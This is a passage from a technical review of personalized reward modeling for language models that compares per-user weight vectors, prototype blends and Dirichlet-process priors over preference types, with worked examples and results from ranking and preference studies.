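Joint training can settle in a poor local optimum, as EM can, because the features and the weights multiply each other. Shenfeld and colleagues start from a singular value decomposition of the table of users and response pairs, which approximates the table by a few underlying patterns. They then refine the result by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large weights. Without the decomposition as a starting point, results varied much more from run to run.

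Once the features are fixed, placing a new user is a logistic regression, which has a single best answer. Suppose there are two features, conciseness and friendliness, and a new user gives three labels. For each one, let $d$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected response:

- The user picks the more concise of two equally friendly responses: $d_1=(1,0)$.
- The user picks a response that is more concise but less friendly: $d_2=(1,-1)$.
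- The user picks the friendlier of two equally concise responses: $d_3=(0,1)$.

The estimate maximizes the log-probability of the three choices minus a penalty on large weights:

$$\log\sigma(v_1)+\log\sigma(v_1-v_2)+\log\sigma(v_2)-\tfrac12\big(v_1^2+v_2^2\big)$$

Setting both slopes to zero gives two equations:

$$v_1=\sigma(-v_1)+\sigma(v_2-v_1),\qquad v_2=\sigma(-v_2)-\sigma(v_2-v_1)$$

Their solution is about $v=(0.69,\,0.11)$. Solving the same problem after each label shows how the estimate develops:

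| Labels used | Weight on conciseness | Weight on friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The third label changes the sign of the weight on friendliness, so the weights are still quite uncertain after three labels. The curvature of the objective gives them rough standard deviations of 0.84 and 0.83, compared with 1 before any labels. The model now predicts a 61% chance that this user would choose a response that is one unit more concise and two units less friendly than the alternative.

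The curvature also shows what to ask next. In the example, the estimate is least certain in the direction where both weights rise or fall together, so a good question would have the user choose between a response that is both concise and friendly and one that is neither. Shenfeld and colleagues choose questions this way. With 15 questions, they matched an accuracy that took more than 40 random questions to reach.

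### How well the weights predict choices

Shenfeld and colleagues trained on 100 labels from each of their simulated users. They also used PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 real participants from many countries. Their method needs users to rate the same pairs, which PRISM's participants did not do, so the team used language models to produce 50 users' preferences for each prompt. With fewer than 10 answers from a new user, their model scored 10–15% higher than a single reward on AUC, a measure of how well a model separates preferred from rejected responses. A separate reward model for each user did poorly and needed about 25 times as much data to catch up, which supports the argument about pooling.

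Another test used 28 human volunteers. Each compared 30 pairs of answers, the first 15 to estimate the volunteer's weights and the other 15 to test them. In the test pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it personalized with the estimated weights. The volunteers preferred the personalized version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This is some of the best evidence for vectors because the people were real and new to the model, and the features came entirely from simulated users. But the comparison was with an ordinary answer, and a version optimized for the average taste might also have won. Showing volunteers answers personalized for somebody else would have tested whether they preferred their own version because it matched their individual tastes or because it was better for people in general.

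Barreto and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 examples, and tested on 500 simulated users not included in training. Ten labels from each new user were enough to predict about 70% of that user's choices. They also tried fitting personal weights to the last layer of an ordinary reward model, which learns one reward for everybody. This did no better than the unmodified model, so it seems that learning the right features requires training on who gave each label. A design similar to Park and colleagues', with a small trainable network on top of a frozen language model, also did poorly with ten labels.

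GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, did no better than chance when given the ten labels in a prompt. But the simulated users had odd tastes, such as liking or disliking adverbs, and a language model may be better at predicting what real people want.

These simulations also favor the method, because each user's choices follow a weighted sum of features, as the model assumes. The tests of EM favored types in the same way. To get closer to real people, Barreto and colleagues used public reward models as the users, reasoning that each had learned from real human labels. They used eight models on UltraFeedback and ten on a second dataset, holding out one at a time and adapting to it with 50 labels. The personal weights matched or beat a single reward in most cases. But these tests excluded examples on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority, so they show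 how much vectors help on contested questions, which may be a small part of what users ask.

### Blending prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, combine types with vectors. Their model builds on the ideal-point model, an old idea from psychology in which each person has a favorite spot in a space of possible items and prefers whatever is closer to it. PAL learns $K$ prototype points, $c_1,\dots,c_K$, and makes each user's ideal point a blend of them:

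$$a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,c_k,\qquad w_{ik}\ge0,\quad\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}=1$$

A learned mapping $g$ places responses and ideal points in the same space, and the reward falls with the squared distance between them:

$$r_i(x,y)=-\,\|g(x,y)-g(a_i)\|^2$$

In a second version, the prompt determines the prototypes, so a person's ideal can depend on the question. In both versions, all users share the mapping and the prototypes. A new user needs only $K$ weights. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough training users, the number of labels each person must give grows with $K$ rather than with the size of the language model's representation.

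If a user's whole weight is on one prototype, that prototype is the user's type. Otherwise, the user is somewhere between types. Although these weights look like the responsibilities in EM, which reflect uncertainty about a person's type that more labels usually resolve, a PAL weight of 0.88 means that the person really is a mixture. More labels only make the estimate of that mixture more precise.

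Chen and colleagues' main language test used the Reddit summarization data, relabeled so that a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority the shorter. They gave PAL ten labels from each new user. The table shows its accuracy beside that of ordinary DPO and a personalized form of DPO:

| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everybody | 58.9% | 55.4% |
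| Personalized DPO with five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL with two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL barely improved on a method with clusters for users it had already seen. Its advantage is in placing new users, although the personalized DPO model treats all new users alike and so couldn't use the ten labels. The data followed only two rules, one favoring longer text and the other shorter, so the test again didn't require any blending.

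The results on real users are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of human choices between generated images, and it reached about 70% accuracy on clean test data, compared with 68% for PickScore, a well-known single reward model. However, PAL did better than earlier models even with $K=1$, which gives everyone the same ideal point, so the gain can't be due to personalization. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict labeling instructions and the large share of labels from a few people removed much of the natural disagreement. When they added artificial disagreement, with one group preferring red tones and the other blue, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

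Shenfeld and colleagues compared PAL, VPL and their own factorized rewards on their simulated users:

| Labels from each new user | Factorized rewards | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

They describe these figures as AUC in the text and as win rates in the caption. Either way, VPL stops improving after ten labels, but the factorized model keeps improving. One plausible reason is that a regression uses each additional label directly, while an encoder must have learned to use that many. On an UltraFeedback benchmark modeled on VPL's, however, Barreto and colleagues' version of factorized rewards reached 61.61%, almost the same as VPL's published 61.49%.

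### Learning about a user in context or online

Two works from 2026 estimate a new person's tastes during use. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* gives a transformer a few of the person's choices and a new pair, and the transformer predicts which of the pair the person will choose, without retraining. In the simplified model that the paper analyzes, the person's choices affect the prediction only through an average of the feature differences $d$. A matrix learned in training converts this average into weights. For the user in our example, the average is $(0.67,\,0)$.

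The paper proves that such a model stays wrong about some new people even with unlimited labels. Each choice can add only a limited amount to the average, so when a strong preference doubles, the average hardly changes. No single matrix can undo this flattening for everyone. The paper proposes recording how long each decision takes, because people decide faster when their preferences are stronger. Under a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the reward gap.

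The paper concludes that adapting to new people from binary labels alone is fundamentally impossible, but its proof covers only models that decode the average with one fixed matrix. Logistic regression can recover the weights from the same labels. People with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so with enough choices we can estimate how strong a preference is.

The in-context experiments compare familiar with unfamiliar populations but don't include a single reward as a baseline. With simulated users, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 92.5% on a familiar population to 69.4% on an unfamiliar one. With response times, it fell from 90.5% to 87.5%. The real data came from 42 people who each made 60 to 200 choices between pairs of foods. Adding response times to 16 example choices raised accuracy on held-out people from 63.1% to 70.5%. The theory averages choices and response times over many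 annotators with identical rewards, so this method of learning individual rewards still relies on types.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutoring service that begins with no preference data. Students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles, and the student picks one. Each student has a hidden weight vector. The paper's method, CODuel, fits a distribution over these vectors to the students who have finished, uses it as the starting belief about the next student, and updates that belief after every choice. It relies on earlier students only while doing so predicts choices better than learning about each student alone.

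Language models played the students. In each of three tests with 350 arrivals, Puech and colleagues measured how far the displayed answers fell short of the student's best options. They scored each method by the share of the avoidable shortfall it removed, compared with showing random styles:

| Method | Eight new student profiles | Students built from traits | Traits plus personal quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
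| The same two styles for everybody | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Learning each student alone | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best weights for each student, known in advance | 85% | 81% | 82% |

CODuel's starting belief is a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, each of which could represent a type. Replacing the mixture with a single wide distribution changed the shortfall by only about 0.3% in the development test, where all 300 students came from eight profiles. Using one narrow type instead, which doesn't allow students to differ, made the shortfall 16% larger. So even in a population with real types, allowing for variation between people mattered more than separating the groups.

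Direct evidence from people is still scarce. In these language studies, only Shenfeld and colleagues' 28 volunteers judged answers personalized for them. For the tutoring study's human check, two of its authors judged 204 comparisons on behalf of the simulated students.

### Costs of a vector

In the logistic regression above, a user with no labels has weights of zero, so all responses score the same and developers need another starting point. PAL can begin with the average of its known users, and CODuel begins with its distribution over past students. Types need a default too, and the shares of the types in the population provide one. With either vectors or types, someone who never labels anything gets no personalization from these methods.

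PAL has an additional limit because it represents each user as a blend of prototypes. It cannot represent anyone whose tastes lie outside the region between the prototypes, however many labels they give. Chen and colleagues suggest adding new prototypes over time but leave this to future work.

Vectors are also hard to interpret. If we replace the example's conciseness and friendliness features with their sum and difference, the weights change from $(0.69,\,0.11)$ to $(0.40,\,0.29)$. Every prediction stays the same, but a user who seemed to care almost entirely about conciseness now seems to care about two things to a similar degree. A network that learns its own features could learn either pair. Shenfeld and colleagues fixed the directions with a statistical rule and asked GPT-4 to name them from the responses that scored highest and lowest. Some of the names, such as "Informal vs. Formal",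 resembled traits they had built into the simulated users, but with real users there would be no list of traits to check the names against.

The modeler also has to choose the length of the vector, a milder form of the problem of choosing K. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain beyond six features on PRISM. Barreto and colleagues found that performance remained good with 32 or more features but warned that too many could turn the model into a separate reward for each person.

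The loss of groups may be the hardest problem with vectors to fix. Chakraborty and colleagues can train a policy for the worst-off type because they have a short list of types. With vectors, each person is a group of one, and protecting the worst-off person can be futile. If two users have exactly opposite weights, any change to a shared policy that helps one hurts the other by the same amount. Every possible user in Barreto and colleagues' simulated population has such an opposite, so a rule that protected the worst-off user would leave the starting policy unchanged.

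Supporters of vectors can reply that users don't need to share a policy. Even on a question that splits people 51% to 49%, an example from Barreto and colleagues, a personalized policy can satisfy everybody. With linear rewards, personalization takes fairly little compute, because a developer can generate several responses and select the one that scores best under the user's weights. But personalization doesn't guarantee that the model predicts unusual users as well as typical ones. To check, a developer would need demographic data or would have to cluster the vectors, which again raises the question of how many groups there are.

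VPL partly handles uncertainty. Its encoder gives a distribution over each user's vector, so the system can detect when it has little information about someone and ask a more useful question. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed. However, the distribution has a single peak. If a user's few labels fit two quite different kinds of people, it must either spread over both or cover only one. VPL also doesn't estimate how many kinds of people exist, although a plot of the users' vectors on the UltraFeedback data shows clusters that match the simulated users.

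CODuel comes closer, because it adds a component when a student fits none of the existing ones and removes components with little support. It also uses a rule from the Dirichlet process to reserve some probability for students unlike any before them. After $n$ students, this probability is at least $20/(20+n)$, which is 20% after 80 students and about 5% after 350. But CODuel keeps only one set of components at a time and has no distribution over how many there should be.

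## The case for a nonparametric prior on the number of types

A Dirichlet process gives a distribution over the number of types, K, which CODuel and the mixtures fitted by EM lack. This is useful because nobody knows K, and searching over candidate values can go wrong, as it did on Chidambaram and colleagues' personality data. With a Dirichlet process, a developer instead specifies how readily new types should appear, fits one model, and gets a probability for each number of types.

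Small groups stand to gain the most from a nonparametric prior. Suppose 1% of annotators share an unusual preference. In a pilot with 100 annotators, the group has one member, so a developer who tunes K on the pilot has no reason to add a type for it. In the full dataset of 10,000 annotators, the group has 100 members, which may be enough to fit a reward function, but a model with K fixed at two assigns them to one of the larger types. A Dirichlet process can add a type for them once their labels provide enough evidence for one.

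### Breaking a stick

The shares of all the types must add up to 1, so we can picture them as pieces of a stick of length 1. Break off a random fraction of the stick for the first type, then a random fraction of what remains for the second, and so on without end. Each type also gets a reward function, drawn at random from a base distribution $G_0$, which is the prior over reward functions. With $a$ for the concentration parameter, this gives

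$$v_k\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,a),\qquad w_k=v_k\prod_{h<k}(1-v_h),\qquad r_k\sim G_0$$

The fraction $v_k$ has mean $1/(1+a)$. With $a=1$, the expected shares of the first three types are 50%, 25% and 12.5%. With $a=5$, they are 17%, 14% and 12%, so the population splits into more, smaller groups. The rest of the model is an ordinary per-annotator mixture. It allows infinitely many types, but a finite set of annotators can belong to only finitely many of them.

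### Seating annotators one at a time

Averaging over all possible shares gives an equivalent description, the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers enter a restaurant one at a time and choose a table. Here the customers are annotators and the tables are types. After $n$ annotators, of whom $m_k$ belong to type $k$,

$$P(\text{next joins type }k)=\frac{m_k}{n+a},\qquad P(\text{next starts a new type})=\frac{a}{n+a}$$

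Suppose the first 100 annotators form two types, one with 80 members and one with 20, and $a=1$. The probability that the next annotator joins the larger type is 79%, the smaller type 20%, and a new type 1%. CODuel uses the second formula with $a=20$ to reserve probability for unfamiliar students.

Adding up the chances of a new type gives the expected number of types among $n$ annotators:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{a}{a+i}\;\approx\;a\log\!\Big(1+\frac{n}{a}\Big)$$

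With $a=1$, the approximation gives about 7 types for 1,000 annotators and about 14 for a million. With $a=5$, it gives about 27 and 61. The count keeps growing as annotators are added, but slowly, because each annotator is less likely than the last to introduce a new type.

These are expectations before anyone has labeled anything. Once there are labels, the chance that annotator $i$ belongs to each type also depends on how well the type predicts that person's choices. As in the E-step of EM, let $p_k(i,j)$ be the probability that type $k$ gives to the person's $j$-th choice, and let $m_k$ now count only the other annotators. Then

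$$P(i\text{ in type }k)\;\propto\;m_k\prod_j p_k(i,j),\qquad P(i\text{ in a new type})\;\propto\;a\int\prod_j p_r(i,j)\,dG_0(r)$$

The first expression is the responsibility from EM, with the type's size in place of its share. The second averages the probability of the person's labels over every reward function a new type might have, and it has no counterpart in EM.

Suppose 800 of the other annotators belong to type 1 and 200 to type 2, with $a=1$. A new annotator's tastes fit neither type, so each of their labels has a probability of 0.2 under type 1 and 0.3 under type 2. If the comparisons are unrelated and the base distribution favors neither response, each label has a probability of 0.5 under a new type.

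| Labels from this person | Type 1 | Type 2 | New type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| 10 | 4% | 53% | 44% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99% |

After five labels, a person whose tastes fit no existing type is still most likely to be assigned to one that predicts their choices worse than chance, because that type has 200 members. After twenty, the labels outweigh the type's size, and the person most likely gets a new type. A second person with the same tastes needs fewer labels to join it, provided the two answered related questions, because the new type already has a reward function fitted to the first person's labels.

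The developer still has to choose the concentration parameter $a$ in place of K. But the data can inform this choice too, if the developer puts a prior on $a$ and estimates it along with the rest of the model.

### Degree choices in Ireland

Statisticians have used nonparametric priors to model people's preferences for over a decade. The best-known case concerns applicants to Irish colleges, who rank up to ten degree programs. In 2000, they had 533 to choose from, and colleges often added programs after the list came out, so the number of programs was open as well. Caron and Teh (2012), in *Bayesian nonparametric models for ranked data*, had already extended the Plackett-Luce model to an unlimited pool of items and applied it to the *New York Times* bestseller lists, but without dividing people into types.

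Caron, Teh and Murphy (2014), in *Bayesian nonparametric Plackett-Luce models for the analysis of preferences*, added preference types to the Plackett-Luce model. Each applicant belongs to a type drawn from a Dirichlet process, and each type has its own rating for every program. To fit the ratings, they treat each ranking as the order in which programs arrive at random times, with higher-rated programs more likely to arrive early. If the times follow exponential distributions, the order of arrival has exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities. Treating the arrival times as hidden variables makes each step of the fitting procedure a draw from a standard distribution.

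Caron and colleagues derive all the groups' ratings from a common parent so that different groups can rate the same programs. If each group's pool of programs were drawn independently, no two groups would have a program in common. Any two applicants who both listed, say, Arts at University College Dublin would then have to be in the same group, and the mixture would collapse into a few huge groups. Reward models avoid this problem because a neural network can score a response that nobody has seen before.

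The data covered all 53,757 applicants of that year. Caron and colleagues found 26 groups with more than ten members, and subject matter defined most of them:

| Group | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Social science and tourism | 3,325 |
| Computer science outside Dublin | 2,803 |
| Computer science in Dublin | 2,225 |
| Programs in Cork, in various subjects | 2,086 |
| Medicine | 1,701 |
| Programs in Galway, in various subjects | 1,627 |
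| Law | 1,273 |
| Mixed | 47 |

The model placed applicants to medicine and applicants to law, the programs with very high entry requirements, in separate groups. Many people in Ireland believed that applicants chased prestige, but in that case one would expect a group that listed both programs. The model also gives the probability that any two applicants belong to the same group. Based on these probabilities, the groups were mostly well separated, with some overlap between applicants to general arts degrees and applicants to arts degrees that require choosing a major in advance.

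Caron and colleagues estimated from the data that the concentration parameter was between 2 and 5. For 53,757 applicants, the logarithmic formula then gives 20 to 46 types, consistent with the roughly 35 they report when counting even the smallest groups.

They also argue that their method can find small groups that an earlier finite mixture could not. In 2006, Gormley and Murphy fitted finite Plackett-Luce mixtures to Irish applications and chose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each additional group by half its number of parameters times the logarithm of the sample size. On data of this size, one more group adds 533 parameters, so it must raise the log-likelihood by about $\tfrac12\times533\times\log 53{,}757\approx2{,}900$. For a group of 47 people, that is 62 per person. Since a ranking of ten programs chosen at random has a log-probability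 of about −63, a group that small could meet this threshold only if the model predicted its members' rankings almost perfectly. A Dirichlet process mixture also penalizes complexity, but the penalty for a new group depends mainly on how much data that group has, so a small group can still improve the fit enough to justify adding it.

The argument is sound, but the Irish results illustrate it poorly. The only small group in the table is the mixed one, whose members' choices are too varied to interpret clearly. All the others have at least 1,225 members. For a group of that size, the BIC requires a log-likelihood gain of about 2.4 per person, which makes each ranking about eleven times as probable. Ten informative ranks could well produce that gain. The earlier finite mixture had also found that subject and location drove the choices. The nonparametric model clearly added detail and a way to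 obtain it without fitting a separate model for every number of groups.

Mollica and Tardella (2015), in *Bayesian Plackett-Luce mixture models for partially ranked data*, instead keep the number of groups finite. They put priors on the ratings and the shares, so their method also expresses uncertainty about both, but only for a given number of groups. To choose that number, they fit a separate model for each candidate and compare the fits using three criteria that balance accuracy against complexity. They use EM to find the most probable set of parameters, then start a sampler from it. With flat priors, the EM step reduces to Gormley and Murphy's method.

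Mollica and Tardella point out that the infinite mixture gives Caron and colleagues thousands of sampled groupings, and that getting a number of groups requires an additional, *ad hoc* rule to pick one. This is a fair objection if the developer wants a definite list of types. But the three criteria are also additional rules, and they could disagree with one another.

### Consensus rankings and films

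Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, test the main claim, that one can learn the number of types without a search. In a Mallows model, each type has a consensus ranking, and a person's own ranking becomes exponentially less probable the further it is from the consensus. For a ranking $R$ of $M$ items, a consensus $\rho$, a distance $d$ and a precision $\lambda$,

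$$P(R\mid\rho,\lambda)=\frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{M}\,d(R,\rho)\Big)$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A common choice of distance adds up how many places each item has moved. People with incomplete rankings or only pairwise choices can take part, because the fitting procedure fills in full rankings that agree with what they said.

The new-type term is easy to compute in the Mallows model. If every consensus ranking is equally likely under the prior, the probability of any person's ranking of $M$ items, averaged over all consensus rankings, is exactly $1/M!$. The corresponding average over neural reward functions has no such formula.

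Zuccato and colleagues simulated 100 people, in three groups of 50, 25 and 25, who ranked 30 items. They generated 30 datasets that kept about the top eight items from each person and another 30 that kept about 30 random pairwise comparisons. They fitted the finite mixture with two to six groups and looked for an "elbow", the point in a plot after which adding groups no longer brings people's rankings much closer to their group's consensus.

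| Data | Method | Found three groups | Found another number | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top eight items | Dirichlet process | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Top eight items | Finite mixture | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| 30 comparisons | Dirichlet process | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 comparisons | Finite mixture | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The concentration parameter was 0.025, which gives a prior expectation of 1.1 types among 100 people. The model's three types therefore came from the data rather than the prior. However, Zuccato and colleagues warn that a Dirichlet process tends to find too many groups, especially when this parameter is large, so the low value may have helped prevent this.

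The finite mixture used a weak rule for choosing K, because reading an elbow off a plot is subjective, and this accounts for all 15 unclear results. Held-out accuracy or the criteria that Mollica and Tardella use might have done better. The gaps of 37 percentage points on top-eight data and 53 on comparisons therefore show how a Dirichlet process compares with an elbow plot, and are weaker evidence about finite mixtures in general.

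In a more convincing result, Zuccato and colleagues gave the finite mixture the correct number of groups, three, and compared its assignment of people with that of the Dirichlet process in the datasets where the Dirichlet process had also found three. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the Dirichlet process scored 0.792 and the finite mixture 0.791 with pairwise comparisons. With top-eight lists, they scored 0.853 and 0.850. When the Dirichlet process finds the right number of groups, it assigns people at least as accurately as a finite mixture given that number in advance.

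Zuccato and colleagues then analyzed real film ratings from MovieLens, keeping 206 users and 50 films. The elbow plot was ambiguous, since two, six and eight groups all looked reasonable. The Dirichlet process put about 98% of its probability on two groups. One had 124 members with an average age of 32, and the other had 82 with an average age of 26. About 30% of the older group were women, compared with 12% of the younger. The model did not use age or gender, so the groups differ in more than their ratings.

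Getting two lists of people from that 98% took further analysis. A standard rule for choosing one grouping from the samples failed to find a meaningful pair of groups, so Zuccato and colleagues applied two ordinary clustering methods to the probabilities that pairs of users belong together. The two methods grouped eight users differently.

Zuccato and colleagues also held out one preference between two films for each user. The Dirichlet process assigned the held-out preference an average probability of 0.68, as did a finite mixture with two groups. The nonparametric prior therefore predicted choices no better than a finite mixture with a good K. But in practice someone has to find that K, and the elbow plot did not settle which value to use.

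### Several orderings inside one language model

The closest work to reward modeling is about choices that language models themselves make. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of items in four tasks. The models picked the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The runaway-car task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with human participants. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The study presented every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, several times over.

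The choices often formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ordering can produce some cycles, so Chawla and colleagues tested whether it could explain the data. With a single ordering and independent noise, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. Chawla and colleagues added up the violations of this rule and compared the total with data simulated from a flexible single-ordering model. The excess was significant in nearly every case, and it persisted when they held the instructions and the order of presentation fixed.

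They then fitted a mixture of orderings. For each comparison, the language model draws a component $k$, then either flips a fair coin, with probability $\alpha_k$, or chooses by Bradley-Terry with that component's scores $\theta_k$. The probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}w_k\Big[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\Big]$$

The shares $w_k$ follow the stick-breaking formula, except that the fifth component takes the remainder. This is a truncated Dirichlet process, which Chawla and colleagues chose partly because it needs no separate step to select the number of components. With $a=0.5$, one of the two values in their simulations, the fifth component has an expected share of about 1%, so the limit of five components hardly changes the prior. The limit can still matter when the data support many components.

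They summarize the result by an effective number of components, $\exp(-\sum_k w_k\log w_k)$. It equals 1 if one component has the whole share and 5 if five share equally. An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly:

| Source of the choices | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
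| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

Nine of the 29 values are close to 1, so the prior doesn't always lead to several components. Two values are close to the cap of 5, and the true number in those cases could be larger. The narrow 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1 on the Moral Machine (4.86 to 4.91) doesn't rule this out, because the model can't assign any probability to more than five components. Four fits converged poorly.

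Chawla and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data with a known number of components. They report good recovery with up to four components and worse recovery with five, although the grid they describe contains one, two, three and five. With one component, the estimated scores matched the true ones almost perfectly. With five, the correlation was still 0.95, and most of the error was in the components with small shares, which are the groups an open K is supposed to help. Recovery also failed when there were many similar components, and whenever random choices dominated.

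The mixture predicted held-out pairs as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases. It improved predictions most on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains to the fits for those two tasks having nearly one component. But by their own counts, four of the seven models have an effective number of components above 2 on city populations, which contradicts that explanation. Extra components therefore don't always improve predictions. The comparison also didn't include a mixture with a fixed, tuned K, so it is stronger evidence for using several orderings than for using the Dirichlet process.

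Components may not always represent values, either. When DeepSeek-R1 ranked cities by population, two components placed Denver third and the largest component placed it 41st, though it is the 19th largest city in the country. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A mixture fitted to human labels could likewise produce a "type" that consists of a common mistake.

The last row of the table covers human choices from the Moral Machine, to which Chawla and colleagues fitted the same model. They found three components. In the largest, with 59% of the comparisons, the choices favored sparing children and pregnant women. In the second, with 26%, they favored sparing doctors, executives and other people of high status over children and pregnant women. The third had 15% and no clear meaning.

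The mixture model from Chawla and colleagues is a good example of what a reward model could gain from not fixing the number of types in advance. A quarter of the comparisons follow a rule nearly opposite to the main one, and a single reward would average the two together. But the model assigns components to comparisons rather than to people, so the result is consistent with either a quarter of people always favoring high status or everyone favoring it a quarter of the time. Chawla and colleagues add that correlated noise could look like several components, and that they have no independent evidence that the components are real.

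### Are these priors unused in reward models?

Chawla and colleagues come closest to a counterexample. They use a Dirichlet process, a Bradley-Terry likelihood and human choices, but they don't train a reward model. Their method estimates a score for each of 50 fixed items, so it can't score a new response, and no language model learns from the scores. The models for degree programs and films also rank items from a catalog. CODuel helps a language model answer people, but it uses only the Dirichlet process's rule for newcomers, and its students are simulated.

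As of October 2026, the evidence is consistent with the claim that nobody has trained a language-model reward on human labels with a Dirichlet process over types, but doesn't prove it. Chakraborty and colleagues, Chidambaram and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues all fix the number of types. None of the 70 titles in Wu and Bodhwani's survey mentions a nonparametric prior. Chawla and colleagues, who know both literatures, list distributional rewards, latent annotator types, user-specific variables and mixture models as recent ways to represent diverse human preferences, but no nonparametric reward model. A list of titles and a short review of related work could still both miss an example, particularly one that mentions the prior only in its methods section, so it is safer to call the approach rare than unused.

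We mostly have to infer why nonparametric priors are rare in reward modeling. Chidambaram and colleagues say that a developer can tune K, the number of types, on held-out data, and Shen and colleagues say that extra components make little difference. These points suggest that leaving K open is unnecessary, but they aren't objections to the Dirichlet process. The explicit reservations come from statisticians who use it. Zuccato and colleagues report that their method runs more slowly than the finite mixture and sometimes has trouble converging, even though they were working with only 206 people and 50 films and used no neural network.

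## Whether people's preferences fall into types at all

Finite mixtures and Dirichlet processes both assume that preferences fall into discrete types, while models that represent each user as a vector don't make this assumption. If preferences vary smoothly from person to person, there is no true number of types, K, to estimate by tuning or with a nonparametric prior.

### What a mixture does to continuous differences

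Suppose people differ only in how much they value brevity, and this taste follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. This population has no groups. A developer who fits two types anyway gets the smallest average squared error by splitting the population at zero and giving everyone the average taste of their half, which is $\pm\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx\pm0.80$. These two values have a variance of $2/\pi$, so two types capture 64% of the variation in taste. With more types, the best choices are:

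| K | Taste of each type | Share of people | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.80, 0.80 | 50%, 50% | 64% |
| 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 27%, 46%, 27% | 81% |
| 4 | −1.51, −0.45, 0.45, 1.51 | 16%, 34%, 34%, 16% | 88% |
| 5 | −1.72, −0.76, 0, 0.76, 1.72 | 11%, 24%, 30%, 24%, 11% | 92% |

Here K reflects the accuracy of an approximation, not the number of distinct groups in the population. The types also change as K grows. With two types, people with tastes of −0.1 and 0.1 belong to different types although they are nearly identical, while people with tastes of 0.1 and 2 share one. With three types, almost half the population moves into a new middle type, drawn equally from the old two. A developer who had named the original types "concise" and "detailed" would have to name them again.

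Approximating preferences with types takes many types when people differ in several ways. Splitting each of seven independent tastes in two produces 128 types, which capture only 64% of the variance. The information-theoretic limit for any set of 128 types is 75%. A user vector needs only seven numbers, although a developer still has to estimate them.

A developer's choice of K would depend largely on the amount of data, because dividing people into more types helps only when there are enough labels to place them. A Dirichlet process would also tend to add types as labels accumulate. At some point it might assign a 98% probability to there being four types, but only on the assumption that types exist. Zuccato and colleagues' finding of two groups of film viewers depends on the same assumption.

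### How people picture each other's motives

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) made a large comparison of continuous and typological models in their research on generosity, *Inferring Hidden Motives*. They used dictator games, in which one player chooses between two pairs of payoffs for themselves and a passive second player. In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer agents make such choices, and each person made 160 predictions about what the agents would choose next. One agent valued both players' payoffs equally, one valued only its own, one preferred to gain while the other player lost, and one preferred to lose.

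In the continuous model, an observer holds a probability distribution over two weights, one for the agent's own payoff and one for the other player's, and updates it after each choice. The typological models allow only a few combinations of weights. Stanley and colleagues placed 25 combinations on a grid and tested every set of three (2,300 models) and of four (12,650 models), plus a sample of larger sets. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood on the participants' predictions, where lower is better. The continuous model scored 5,811 and the best typological model about 8,470. The continuous model assigned the participants' predictions an average probability of about 65%, compared with about 53% for the best typological model, over 13,280 predictions.

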